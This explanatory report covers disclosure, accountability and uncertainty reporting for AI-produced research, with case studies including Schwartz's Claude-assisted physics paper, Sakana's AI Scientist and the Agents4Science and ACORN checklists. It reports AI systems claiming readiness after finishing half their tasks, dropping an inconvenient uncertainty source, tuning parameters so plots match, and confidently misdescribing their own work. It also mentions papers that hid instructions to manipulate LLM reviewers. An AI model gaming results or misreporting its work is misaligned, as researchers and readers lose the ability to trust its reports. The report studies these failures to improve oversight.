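# Disclosure, human accountability and uncertainty reporting for research produced largely by AI systems

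## What it means for AI to produce research, and who answers for it

AI systems do a growing share of scientific research, and in some cases nearly all of the work behind a paper. These systems, called AI research agents, are language models with tools that plan a study, write and run code, and report results without a person directing each step. Most journals, conferences and preprint servers still accept only humans as authors. They ask those people to disclose what the AI did and to be accountable for the paper, which means answering for its content, correcting its errors and bearing the consequences of them.

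AI systems can now produce papers cheaply and quickly. *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of the field by Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), cites one system that generated papers for about $15 each and another that produced 100 in 228 hours. But they write that AI systems can often produce a plausible result faster than they can prove it correct.

### A physics paper written through text prompts

In December 2025 Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, set out to produce a paper in quantum field theory without editing any files himself. He recounts in *Vibe physics* that he typed instructions to Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, which ran inside a tool that let it write and execute programs. The paper concerns the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the debris from collisions of electrons and positrons. The usual approximations break down at a kink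 in the C-parameter's distribution, and Schwartz had the idea of repairing the prediction there. Claude did the derivations, simulations, statistical analysis, figures and text, over about 110 drafts. The work took two weeks, and Schwartz would have expected it to take a year.

By the end of the third day Claude had a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references, and it soon looked professional. Then Schwartz read it closely. His account shows how many separate places there are where a person may look, or may not:

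- Schwartz picked a problem that he was confident he could solve himself, so that he could check every step.
- Claude and two other models, GPT and Gemini, drafted the plan, which ran to 102 tasks. Claude finished 7 of the 14 tasks in the first stage and reported that it was ready for the next. Schwartz noticed the gap.
- The simulation code ran, but Claude struggled with factors of 2 and with the binning of histograms.
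- Formulas in the draft often differed from the ones in Claude's own notes.
- Claude had adjusted parameters so that plots would match. For one figure Schwartz had asked for an uncertainty band built from three sources of uncertainty. Claude left one of them out because it seemed too large, then smoothed the curve.
- The central formula, on which everything after it depended, was wrong. Claude had carried it over unmodified from a different physical system. Schwartz did not spot this right away either, and he needed hours to confirm it.
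- Schwartz had GPT and Gemini check the calculations. Agreement among the three models was a good sign, but he still found a few places where all three had missed terms.

A reader of the early draft would have seen none of this. If Schwartz had stopped there, the paper would have carried the same name and looked just as professional.

An expert supervised nearly every step of that project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without such close supervision. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 in model credits for each. The agents chose the hypotheses, wrote the code, ran the experiments and wrote two papers. People stepped in three times: to fix a software bug, to extend the deadline by a day, and to ask for a more readable rewrite.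 Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections. They objected to hand-picked data and to conclusions far broader than the experiments supported.

The faults differ from those Schwartz found. Kirgis and colleagues went through the logs and the code and saw no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results; if anything, the agents gave up attractive claims too readily. Comparing the paper with its files would expose an altered plot, but spotting a badly chosen dataset takes somebody who knows the subject. One physics project and two machine-learning papers are too few to show how common either fault is, but they show that "a human checked it" can refer to quite different kinds of checking.

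### From language editing to AI author

Most papers that involve AI are far less extreme. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) read the AI-use statements in 160 randomly drawn submissions to ICLR 2027, a large machine-learning conference, and sorted them by the greatest AI involvement each described. They added a level at each end for their own experiment, making a six-level scale.

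| Level | What the AI did, at most | Submissions | Words from a real statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing | 0 | |
| Writing | Editing, translation, literature search, formatting | 61 | "light language editing, readability polishing" |
| Code | Help with code as well | 37 | "debugging code" |
| Research help | Ideas, analysis or interpretation that the authors then acted on | 37 | "feedback on conceptual framing, experimental design" |
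| Agent | Research work largely on its own, such as running experiments | 24 | "setting up experiments, inspecting results" |
| AI author | Everything, from the idea to the text | 0 | |

The remaining submission used AI only as part of the method under study. So about one paper in seven reported agent-level work, and none reported using no AI. These descriptions are self-reported, and many are vague. An AI that "assisted" with experiments may have fixed a script or run the whole study. Leysen and colleagues assigned each unclear statement the lowest level of AI use consistent with it, so their count of papers with agent-level work is more likely too low than too high.

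A single scale of AI involvement also hides the difference between doing the work and supplying the idea. For *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), Claude formalised the mathematical model, wrote all the simulation code, searched the literature, drafted the text and made the figures, while the one human author supplied the original observation and the core hypothesis. The paper would rank near the top by AI's share of the labour but near the bottom by its share of the original idea. Naming the tool is not enough to show how much the AI did. In *The Agentic Scientist*, Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) describe a Sakana AI system that can assist a researcher or run a whole study. They used a development version as an assistant on a paper that the conference ALIFE 2026 accepted after limited human edits and verification, and ran the system without human direction on other problems.

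### What a reader needs to know

A paper's place on the scale shows which parts the AI produced, but not who checked those parts or how much the result would change if someone repeated the work. All three can vary independently. For example, Schwartz's paper is near the top of the scale, but he checked it more thoroughly than many authors check work done by hand.

*Selecting and Composing Agent Design Patterns* (2026), a software-engineering paper, is unusually frank about its use of AI. It reports that OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, helped develop the experimental design, implement the systems, interpret the results and draft much of the text. It also acknowledges that the researchers did not consistently record the exact model versions, which anyone repeating the work would want. The paper does not count AI review as independent human judgment, and it treats each co-author's approval as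 a separate human step. Schwartz's experience supports this caution about AI review, since the models that checked one another could share a blind spot.

Most of the ICLR statements include an assurance that the authors reviewed or verified the AI's work. Such an assurance is easy to write, but one way to test it is to ask the authors about their paper. *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes an editor at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* who did this. The editor asked basic questions about what problem the paper addressed, what a symbol stood for, and where the body of the paper supported a conclusion in the abstract. The authors reportedly could not answer, so none of them was in a position to take responsibility for the paper, however much of it a model had written.

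### The argument of early 2023

Editors first had to settle who answers for AI output when research works began listing language models as authors. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. By late January 2023, Stokel-Walker's *Nature* news story, *ChatGPT listed as author on research papers*, had identified four such works. ChatGPT was one of twelve authors on a preprint about medical education. It also appeared in the byline of an editorial in a nursing journal, whose editor called the credit an oversight, and of a perspective article in the journal *Oncoscience*. The fourth work, posted to a French preprint server in June 2022, credited the older model GPT-3.

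The editors replied that a program cannot be an author because authorship requires accountability and a program cannot be held accountable. Magdalena Skipper, the editor-in-chief of *Nature*, made nearly this argument to Stokel-Walker. Holden Thorp, who edits the *Science* journals, pointed out in Science (2023) that authors there certify that they themselves are accountable for the research. He also banned AI-generated text and figures, with violations to count as scientific misconduct.

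People who accepted the second premise did so for different reasons. Richard Sever, a co-founder of the preprint servers bioRxiv and medRxiv, told Stokel-Walker that authors take on legal responsibility for their work. Steinn Sigurdsson of arXiv, the preprint server for physics and related fields, said that a program cannot consent to terms of use or to the distribution of a paper. Matt Hodgkinson, a research integrity specialist, granted that a model might meet one of the usual conditions for authorship, a significant scholarly contribution. He said the obstacle was the other condition, that an author must be able to agree to the role and take responsibility for at least part of the study.

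A company could conceivably sign terms on behalf of its model and insure the model's errors. This would partly address the legal worries but not the moral one. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, makes the moral case against AI authorship, arguing that agents that can perform research independently still cannot be held morally responsible for what they contribute. On this view, greater research ability alone does not bring a system closer to authorship.

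The first premise is easier to dispute. Schwartz wanted to list Claude as a co-author but found that arXiv forbade it, for what he thought was a good reason. But he also noted that graduate students often appear on papers they cannot fully understand, and that everyone then blames the supervisor for mistakes. If every author had to answer for the whole paper, many students would not qualify. The example doesn't undermine Hodgkinson's weaker version, that each author is responsible for their own part, because a student can at least be questioned about that part and can suffer for getting it wrong.

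Even if the argument is sound, it settles little beyond who can be listed as an author. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Academic Publishers Are Missing the Point on ChatGPT* (2023), a guest post on a publishing blog, complained that publishers had answered a question few were asking and avoided the one that mattered, how authors may use such tools in their own work. Pennock partly answers that question by giving the human user three duties: to oversee the agent carefully, disclose its contribution accurately, and answer questions from other scientists and the public. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose rules many medical journals follow, likewise allows only humans to be authors and requires them to disclose AI use.

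### Credit, responsibility and liability

A byline traditionally gives people credit for their work. It also makes them responsible for getting the work right, and for explaining and correcting it when it is wrong. And it helps establish legal liability, meaning who has signed the licence and who could face a claim for damages.

Credit and responsibility are already somewhat separate when a human research assistant does part of the work, and the philosopher Kyle van Oosterum uses that comparison for AI. As Weinberg (2026) reports in *What May Artificial Intelligence Do for Writers?*, van Oosterum holds that, other things equal, a writer may ask a language model to do whatever they may ask a person to do. On this view, passing off a model's article as one's own is wrong because, like using an undisclosed ghostwriter, it takes credit for someone else's work. The writer is still responsible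 for errors, just as they may not blame an assistant for a mistake in print. Schwartz made the same division in his acknowledgments, crediting Claude with all the calculations, simulations, figures and manuscript preparation while declaring himself fully responsible for the content.

The objection to human-only bylines is about credit. If Claude did the calculations and wrote the text, a paper that names only a human misdescribes who did the work, even if it assigns the blame properly. In *Human slop, AI criticism, and schmauthorship*, Earp (2026) published an essay produced mainly by Claude and told readers to take the name in the byline as something like editorship, or "schmauthorship", since no existing word fitted. The journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* faced the same difficulty in August 2026 when, to start a debate, it knowingly published an article written mostly by AI (Linacre,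 2026, *Philosophically speaking*). In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein explained that he had supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments, corrected errors and approved the drafts, much as a heavy-handed supervisor works with a doctoral student. Within weeks the journal decided to prohibit AI-authored content, according to Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*.

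Other venues have credited AI as an author while keeping humans responsible for the work. An education journal at East China Normal University invited papers with an AI as first author and a human as corresponding author, and kept logs of what the AI generated. 北京青年报 reported in *AI是科研“副驾驶”人类必须紧握方向盘* (2026) that the journal received 724 submissions in half a year, many with invented references and broken chains of reasoning. Some computer-science venues have also required an AI as first author.

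The objection is strong against a byline alone but much weaker when a full disclosure statement accompanies it, because the statement can describe the work more exactly than any order of names. A practical problem remains, since hiring committees and citation indexes count names and few of them take acknowledgments into account.

### How far a result would move

Even if a paper discloses everything and its authors take responsibility for every line, its main number may change when the work is repeated. As an older example of this problem, Kirgis and colleagues cite NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, which sent the same papers to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the accept-or-reject decisions, and repeating the review would have led to the rejection of about half of the accepted papers.

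In computational work, some of the variation in results comes from chance. Programs draw random numbers, for instance to set a model's starting values or shuffle its training data, and the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, determines those draws. Some also comes from implementation details, which are choices in code or settings that papers often leave out, such as the histogram bins in Schwartz's simulations. The evaluation protocol is the full procedure that turns a system's outputs into a score: the data, the prompts, the number of attempts, the grader and the scoring rule. When Lange and colleagues have their system draft a research task, it must use one evaluation to search for a good program and an independent one, on different data, to score the winner. The best of many candidates on one set of data scores well partly by luck, and testing it on fresh data removes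 that advantage.

Suppose an agent runs a new training method once and reports 78% accuracy, compared with 75% for the old one. Someone then runs the same code with five seeds and gets 70%, 72%, 74%, 76% and 78%. The mean is 74%, so the reported 78% came from a lucky run.

The standard deviation measures how far single runs typically lie from the mean. The five distances are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. Their squares add up to 40, dividing by one less than the number of runs gives 10, and the square root of 10 is about 3.2 points. The standard error measures how uncertain the mean itself is, and equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 3.2/√5, or about 1.4 points. Adding runs shrinks the standard error but leaves the standard deviation roughly the same, because single runs still vary as much as before. If a paper prints "74 ± 1.4" without naming the quantity,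 readers may therefore think the method is steadier than it is.

A 95% confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. If many people repeated the whole experiment and each computed such a range, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true mean. For five runs, assuming the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the range is the mean plus or minus 2.78 standard errors, which gives 74 ± 3.9, or about 70.1 to 77.9. The old method's 75 lies inside that range, so the results no longer support a claim of improvement, even before considering how many seeds the 75 is based on.

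The interval covers only variation between the five runs, which all used the same code and grader. If a stricter grader took ten points off every run, the mean would drop to 64 and the interval would run from about 60.1 to 67.9, as wide as the first but not overlapping it. Both intervals would be correct for their own protocol, but neither would show how much the score depends on the grader.

An AI research agent adds another source of variation, because a second run of the agent, unlike a rerun of its code, might choose a different dataset, metric or hypothesis. Researchers have begun to measure that spread directly. The uncertainty band in Schwartz's figure showed a different kind of spread, which came from redoing one calculation under different settings and involved no seeds. When Claude left out the variation that seemed too large, the prediction looked more certain than the physics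 justified.

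## The AI Scientist: an AI-written paper sent to blind peer review

In early 2025, reviewers at a machine-learning workshop gave passing scores to a paper that an AI system had written from start to finish. The Tokyo company Sakana AI built the system, called The AI Scientist, with researchers at the University of Oxford, the University of British Columbia and the Vector Institute in Toronto. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) described it in *Nature* in March 2026. Unlike Schwartz, who corrected Claude's errors, The AI Scientist's developers left its output unedited to see how reviewers would judge it. They then published their own list of the output's faults.

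### From a topic to a finished PDF

The AI Scientist has two versions. For the first, from 2024, a person must supply a template (working code for a standard experiment), which the system then modifies. The second, v2, starts without a template. The team used v2 for the workshop papers.

Within a given research area, a language model generates a series of ideas, each with a title, a rationale and an experimental plan. The system then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and discards ideas that are too similar to published work.

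The model writes an experiment plan and a Python script, which the system runs immediately. If the script crashes, the system stores the error message. If it works, the system plots the results, and a model that can read images checks the plots. Each attempt is a node in a tree, and the system extends several nodes in parallel by fixing broken scripts or improving working ones. The search has four stages: getting a prototype to run, tuning its settings, carrying out the main study, and running ablations, which remove or alter one component at a time to see how much it matters. After each stage, a language model picks the best node as the starting point for the next. For the workshop papers, the team allowed 21 nodes in the first stage and 12 in each of the others, with up to an hour per node. The system also reruns selected experiments with different seeds to report a mean and standard deviation.

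A model then turns the notes and plots into a paper in the venue's format, finds literature to cite, and revises the draft after automatic checks of the typesetting and captions. The whole process takes from several hours to about 15 hours.

The last step is an automated review. A language model writes five reviews under the NeurIPS guidelines and merges them into one decision. Lu and colleagues tested this reviewer on past ICLR submissions. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers, was 69%. On papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training, it was 66%. Human reviewers also scored 66% in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment with two committees, though on a different set of papers. These figures measure agreement with human decisions, so a program could reach them while missing the same errors that human reviewers miss.

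### What people chose

Nobody edited the code, results, figures or text of the submitted papers. But people chose the workshop and gave the system its theme, deep-learning methods that disappoint in practice. They rewrote the prompt to steer one batch of ideas towards real-world fields such as agriculture, and found suitable datasets. They also decided which outputs to keep at each stage. The preprint of the *Nature* paper, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* by Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), lists the same team in a different order and gives the numbers in a long supplement.

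| Submitted paper | Ideas generated | Experimental attempts | Write-ups | Workshop reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularization | 25 | 8 | 24 | Scores of 6, 7 and 6 |
| Label noise and calibration | the same 25 | 6 | 7 | Below the bar |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 | Below the bar |

The team picked three papers from 161 ideas, 30 experimental attempts and 37 write-ups. It checked whether the idea suited the workshop, whether the code ran and tested the stated hypothesis, and whether the draft was properly formatted. The team set out to document this selection, but its earlier technical report, *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), describes it differently. The report gives about twenty ideas in each of two batches and mentions scientific quality as a reason for choosing one manuscript over another.

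The developers argue that this filtering only saved money and reviewers' time, because the chosen papers would have existed anyway among many weaker ones. That is a fair answer to who wrote the text, but it does not show how good the system's typical paper is. In the technical report, Yamada and colleagues say they were not trying to measure this. They wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that survived review. A disclosure statement reading "written entirely by AI" would have been true of the accepted paper but would have left out the 23 other write-ups that people set aside.

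### The arrangement with the workshop

The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", was part of ICLR 2025 and welcomed negative results. Before submitting, the team obtained permission from the conference leaders and workshop organisers. The reviewers were in effect the subjects of an experiment, so the team also obtained approval from the University of British Columbia's behavioural research ethics board. The team agreed with the organisers to submit only three papers, to avoid overburdening the reviewers.

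Reviewers knew in advance that some submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones, and they could decline to review such papers. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), three of the 43 submissions came from the system. The technical report, however, says that reviewers learned of the experiment only after peer review. Both accounts can be true if reviewers first heard of the possibility and later got the details.

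All sides had agreed beforehand that the team would withdraw its papers after review, whatever the outcome, and that the papers would not appear on OpenReview, the site where ICLR makes submissions public.

The paper on compositional regularization received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its mean score of 6.33 was above the average acceptance threshold and in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The workshop accepted about 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. Because of the withdrawal, the organisers skipped the meta-review, the final step at which they could have rejected the paper. They told the team they would most likely have accepted it. The team's own reviewers rated it a borderline accept for a workshop and not good enough for the main conference.

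Using its normal conference prompt, the system's automated reviewer rated all three papers below the acceptance threshold. After the team adjusted the prompt for a workshop, the automated reviewer passed the one that the human reviewers had liked.

Two of the three human reviewers let the team publish their reports. One gave the paper a 7 and was fairly confident. The other gave it a 6 and chose a confidence level that, on the review form, means the reviewer quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper. The result shows that one selected paper could get through this process, which is all the team set out to test.

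### What reviewers could have seen

The accepted paper tests whether adding a penalty during training helps a small neural network learn to solve new arithmetic problems more reliably. The network is an LSTM, which reads a sequence one symbol at a time. It converts each symbol into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then updates a running memory, called the hidden state. The penalty discourages large changes from one step to the next, but according to the paper, it did not help.

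The team annotated the PDF line by line and reviewed the code. These are the main errors it found:

| Error | Visible in the PDF? |
|---|---|
| Many test problems also appeared in the training data | Only indirectly, and the text stated the opposite |
| The formula applies the penalty to the hidden state, but the code applied it to the embeddings | No |
| Some listed settings, such as penalty weights and dropout rates, differ from those in the code | No |
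| The text calls two models similar, but the figure shows one at 100% and the other far lower | Yes, in the appendix |
| The text gives an accuracy of about 84%, but the figure it cites reaches only about 40% | Yes |
| A caption describes falling accuracy where the plot shows rising error | Yes |
| The paper credits the LSTM to a 2016 textbook instead of the 1997 paper by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber | Yes, to someone who knows the field |

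The second row shows that careful reading does little to catch a wrong description. One of the published reviews summarises the method as a penalty on the hidden state and praises the idea. The reviewer understood the text correctly, but the text described a different experiment from the one the system ran.

The overlap between training and test data matters most, because the paper is about problems that were not in the network's training data. The team generated the data ten times and found that on average about 57% of the test set also appeared in the training set. Judging by the published code, the overlap was even larger. Each problem joins two digits from 1 to 9 with an operator, such as 3+5. Addition and multiplication give 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 possible problems, and the training set consists of 1,000 random draws from them. The chance that a given problem is missing from the training set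 is (161/162)^1000, or about 0.2%, so almost every test problem would have been in the training data.

The team's lower figure comes from counting repeated test problems only once. The 200 test draws contain about 115 different problems, and 115 divided by 200 is about 57%. On either count, the network was often tested on problems from its training data, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the penalty helps with new ones.

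A suspicious reviewer could have worked this out, since the PDF gave the sizes of both sets and examples such as "3+4". But it also described the test problems as "not seen during training", and reviewers normally accept such statements without checking them.

The reviewers also seem to have missed some of what the paper did include. In one published review, the reviewer asks whether models with attention, a mechanism that lets a network weigh different parts of its input, would do better. The appendix already contained that comparison. The attention model scored 100% and the plain LSTM 85%, which the text wrongly described as no real improvement. When the team reran the experiment with numbers from 10 to 19, the attention model fell to 56% and the plain LSTM to 0%, so the perfect score was largely due to an easy task.

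The team's own screening also missed errors. It included a check for missing references, but the submitted paper on label noise had question marks in place of three citations. That paper also reported a measure of miscalibration as 0.35, although its own figure showed about 0.24.

### An outside test of the first version

Most of this evidence comes from the developers. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran an independent test in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, but they tested the first version, which needs a template, with GPT-4o as its language model. Their results do not apply directly to the workshop papers.

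The evaluators gave the system code for a simple film-recommendation algorithm, a small dataset of ratings and two starter ideas, and asked for ways to save energy. The system added ten ideas and classed all twelve as novel, although several were established techniques. Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven each led to a manuscript, and four of those contained wrong or hallucinated numbers. In one experiment, the system planned to compare four values of a setting but left it at 2 throughout, and it never reran the baseline that its method appeared to beat. The manuscripts gave no confidence intervals. Each manuscript cost about $6 in model fees and took about 3.5 hours of human work.

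The automated reviewer of that version recommended rejecting all seven manuscripts but missed their most serious errors. It also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including four that human reviewers had accepted. The reviewer in the *Nature* paper agrees better with humans, but it uses a later model, so its results do not contradict these.

The four-out-of-seven result comes from a single dataset and too small a sample to give an error rate for the system. The developers got a better result when they checked one paper from the first version, written with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that its main numbers matched the experimental logs exactly. But the text named the wrong graphics chips (the system had no way of knowing which were used) and described a result that had worsened from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement". The difference from Beel and colleagues' findings could come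 from the model, the task or the choice of example.

All of these results are now dated. The workshop papers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for code and GPT-4o for feedback, while the methods section in *Nature* already names newer models. Agents in 2026, such as those Kirgis and colleagues tested, can work on an open research question for days, and Sakana has built a newer system. A conference, Agents4Science, has since invited papers with AI as first author, and newer audits trace the numbers in agent-written papers back to individual runs.

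### Should the paper have been published?

Lu and colleagues withdrew the paper because they did not want to set a precedent for publishing fully automated research before scientists had agreed how to disclose and evaluate it. This reason would apply even to a flawless paper. Beel and colleagues also think venues should not accept fully AI-generated papers for now, but their reason is that the tools are unreliable. They want the position reviewed regularly as the tools improve.

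Others would judge an AI-written paper like any other, because a result is right or wrong whoever wrote it up, and blind review is meant to keep the author's identity out of the decision. Human researchers also let test data leak into training data, and reviewers can reject a weak paper without a special rule about AI. In the supplement, the developers, Yamada and colleagues, raise the possibility of judging a submission on its scientific merit first, in case knowing that an AI wrote it would bias reviewers.

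Treating the paper like any other, though, would also have meant requiring someone, as venues normally do, to vouch that the text accurately describes the experiment and to correct it if it does not. The conditions of the test ruled that out, since any correction would have spoiled the demonstration that the AI had done everything. Publishing the paper as submitted would have put a false statement about its test data into the scientific literature. That is a better reason for withdrawing it than the worry about precedent. If the team had separated the data, rerun the experiment, corrected the text and taken responsibility for the result, only the worry about precedent would have remained, and that worry weakens as venues adopt rules.

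The workshop's procedure could serve as a model for such rules. The organisers knew about the AI's role from the start, and reviewers judged the papers without knowing which ones it had written. The procedure lacked a step for telling readers about the AI's role on publication. Sakana AI now watermarks its AI-generated papers and recommends that others do the same. Beel and colleagues would go further and publish complete logs, including prompts, code changes and abandoned runs. In this case, the logs would have shown how many attempts it took to produce the accepted paper.

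Withholding a paper's origin from reviewers has a drawback, however. If they had known that an AI system had written the paper and that nobody had corrected it, they would have had good reason to ask for the code, which contained the worst errors.

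## Agents4Science and ACORN: checklists that record what the AI did

Outsiders know how Sakana AI's system produced its workshop paper because the developers chose to publish a long account. A standard checklist lets editors collect such facts from every author in a form readers can compare. The conference Agents4Science tried such a checklist in October 2025 with papers written mainly by AI. ACORN, a checklist for any research that uses AI agents, followed in November 2026. Both checklists rely on authors to report truthfully what the AI did and what people checked.

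### A conference that required an AI first author

Researchers at Stanford University and Together AI organised Agents4Science as a one-day online event. They argued in *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025) that existing norms encourage researchers to hide or minimise AI's contributions, which makes its role hard to study. They therefore required AI authorship. The published rules let people offer ideas, check output and give feedback, but the AI had to do the coding, figures and writing. Human co-authors had to document what they had done, whereas disclosures usually cover what the AI did.

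Authors had to complete two checklists with each submission, as Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, explain. The organisers adapted the first from the NeurIPS conference. It covers research methods and ethics, whoever did the work. The second, the AI Involvement Checklist, splits a project into four stages:

- hypothesis development, meaning how the authors arrived at the topic and the research question
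- experimental design and implementation, including writing and running the code
- data analysis and interpretation of the results
- writing

For each stage the authors chose one of four levels.

| Level | Who did the work |
|---|---|
| A | People did at least 95% |
| B | People did 50–95% |
| C | AI did 50–95% |
| D | AI did at least 95% |

Authors could also explain each choice and describe the AI's failings. These explanations are more informative than the letters. For *LECTOR* (2025), a paper on scheduling revision for learners, people supplied a direction and some existing papers, and the AI developed the rest of the hypothesis. During writing, people only fixed formatting and did jobs the AI had repeatedly failed at, such as deleting the instructions from the checklist. For *Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction* (2025), a person acted as a mentor who approved or rejected the AI's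 ideas.

The percentages look more exact than they are, because authors may count hours, words or ideas. *The Novelty Bottleneck* combined a human's idea with AI labour, so the same stage could get an A or a D depending on what one counts. The letters also don't show who checked the work, and neither does the scale for the ICLR statements.

### From 315 submissions to 48 papers

The conference received 315 submissions, and the organisers desk-rejected 62 as incomplete. Three LLM reviewers (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) each scored the other 253 on a scale from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went to a human expert, who did not see the LLM reviews. The organisers accepted 48 papers, about one in five of those reviewed.

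GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.3, Claude 3.0 and Gemini 4.2. On the 79 papers that a person also scored, GPT-5 differed from the human score by 0.9 points on average and Gemini by 2.7. Gemini's review described one paper as "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had left experiments unfinished or shown only the good results. The LLM reviewers caught contradictions within papers, such as a statistic that was 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table. Such faults are visible in the PDF, unlike the worst errors in Sakana's paper.

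Of all submissions, 23.3% had level D at all four stages, compared with only 14.9% of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that better papers involved people more. The evidence for that is thin. About seven accepted papers had level D throughout, when the share among submissions would have predicted about eleven, and a gap of four papers could well be chance. AI did most of the work at every stage in 56.7% of submissions and 55.3% of accepted papers, which is hardly a difference. The levels are also self-reported, and authors at this conference had a reason to exaggerate the AI's part, whereas authors elsewhere often have a reason to understate it.

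The clearest evidence of errors came from the organisers' software, which searched the web for every cited work and flagged those it could not find. Only 111 papers, or 44%, had no flagged references. Some flagged works may exist, but any co-author could have caught an invented reference with a quick search, so the high rate suggests that many did not look. The authors themselves reported invented references, overstated conclusions, faulty code and a lack of original ideas. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) submitted papers from their own AI system to the conference, and in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* they describe similar trouble with citations, interpreting results and detecting fabricated descriptions. Bianchi and colleagues' software also found two papers with hidden instructions meant to manipulate the LLM reviewers, and the conference rejected both.

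The organisers made the papers, reviews and checklists public, and they recommend that journals adopt a similar, more detailed checklist.

### ACORN, section by section

ACORN (AI Co-Scientist Reporting Norms) is more detailed. Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek (2026), psychologists at Cambridge, started from GUIDE-LLM, a consensus checklist for the use of language models in behavioural and social science. GUIDE-LLM does not cover agents, which make many decisions on their own during a project, so Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek adapted its items to agents and compared the result with the AI policies of seven large publishers. Version 0.1.0 has 17 core and 5 optional items in seven sections. Anyone can propose changes on its website.

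An agent drafts the checklist from its own history of the project, and the authors correct and approve it. The last column below is an estimate of how much of each section could come from that history.

| Section | What it records | Is it in the agent's history? |
|---|---|---|
| A. Agent | Which model, and any added context such as skills (reusable instructions for an agent) | Mostly |
| B. Instructions | What people told the agent to do, with anonymised transcripts as an option | Yes, for the sessions it can read |
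| C. Contribution | What the agent did in each research role | Its own part |
| D. Decisions | Where people agreed or disagreed with the agent's decisions, and why | The decision, but often not the reason |
| E. Verification | How far people checked the output, whether they registered a plan in advance, and how flexible the analysis was | Little about checks done elsewhere |
| F. Reproducibility | Code, materials and computing environment | Mostly |
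| G. Data protection | Privacy, and ethics approval for processing data with an agent | Rarely |

Section C uses CRediT (the Contributor Roles Taxonomy), a standard list of 14 roles that many journals use to show who did what on a paper. The roles include conceptualization, software, formal analysis, validation, supervision and writing the original draft. An agent can be listed under "software" without becoming an author, which partly answers the objection that a human-only byline misdescribes who did the work. But the list was made for people, and some roles fit agents badly. For example, an agent that tests its own code has arguably done some "validation", but a reader might take that to mean an independent check.

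Section D covers decisions that a byline or a list of tasks would miss. In *Autonomous Analysis of Thermoelectric Materials Big Data by Multi-Agentic AI*, Hashimoto and Tomai (2026) had nine AI agents analyse published measurements of thermoelectric materials, which turn heat into electricity. In one series of 100 analyses, the agents at first predicted a property called the Seebeck coefficient, but late in the series 12 analyses switched to predicting zT, a measure of a material's overall efficiency. The start-up messages had not clearly called for this change. A coordinating agent had written the new target into a planning document, and the surviving records contain no reason for it. As a result, accuracy figures from before and after the switch cannot be compared directly.

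In Section E, authors report checks and analytical flexibility, which matters because another defensible analysis of the same data can lead to a different finding.

### Should the agent write the first draft?

Agents are good at recording details that people forget. Neither Hashimoto and Tomai nor *Selecting and Composing Agent Design Patterns* had a full record of model versions. An agent that filled in section A during the work could have kept one. Having an agent draft the form also takes authors little effort, which matters because the form is voluntary. Since the form is machine-readable, researchers could use it to study AI use across thousands of papers.

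An agent can also misdescribe its own project. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, describes errors Claude Fable 5 made while helping to prepare that paper. The model gave accurate tables of results, but it misdescribed the purpose of one script, wrongly stated that the study had no test of long chains of reasoning, and criticised the study's panel of models without checking how the panel was structured. The false statements were as confident as the true ones, and Sánchez found them only by questioning inconsistencies and going back to the source documents. This single incident gives no error rate, but an agent drafting a checklist also has to describe what scripts are for and how a study is designed.

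The agent also has no access to what people did away from the screen. The session history may not show that a researcher spent an afternoon comparing numbers with a lab notebook. The agent may also write that the authors reviewed the results when nobody did, because such statements are common in published papers. A model asked why the thermoelectric agents switched to zT could likewise give a plausible reason that played no part in the decision.

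Human approval is meant to catch these errors, but people correct a written sentence more easily than they notice a missing one. It would be safer for the agent to draft sections A, B and F, and for the authors to write section E before they see any draft. For section D, the agent could list the decisions and the people could supply their own reasons.

Following their own procedure, Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek had Claude Code, an Anthropic coding agent, draft their disclosure statement, which they then reviewed and updated. The statement gives the software versions and credits the agent with the checklist's first draft, the website and the acronym. The agent also matched the publishers' policies to the checklist, so the claim that ACORN complies with them depends partly on how well the two authors checked that work. One of them tested the drafting tool, but the paper reports no figures on how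 often drafts are wrong or how often people catch the errors. Planting errors in drafts and counting how many are corrected would be a simple way to measure how often people catch them.

### Three statements about checking

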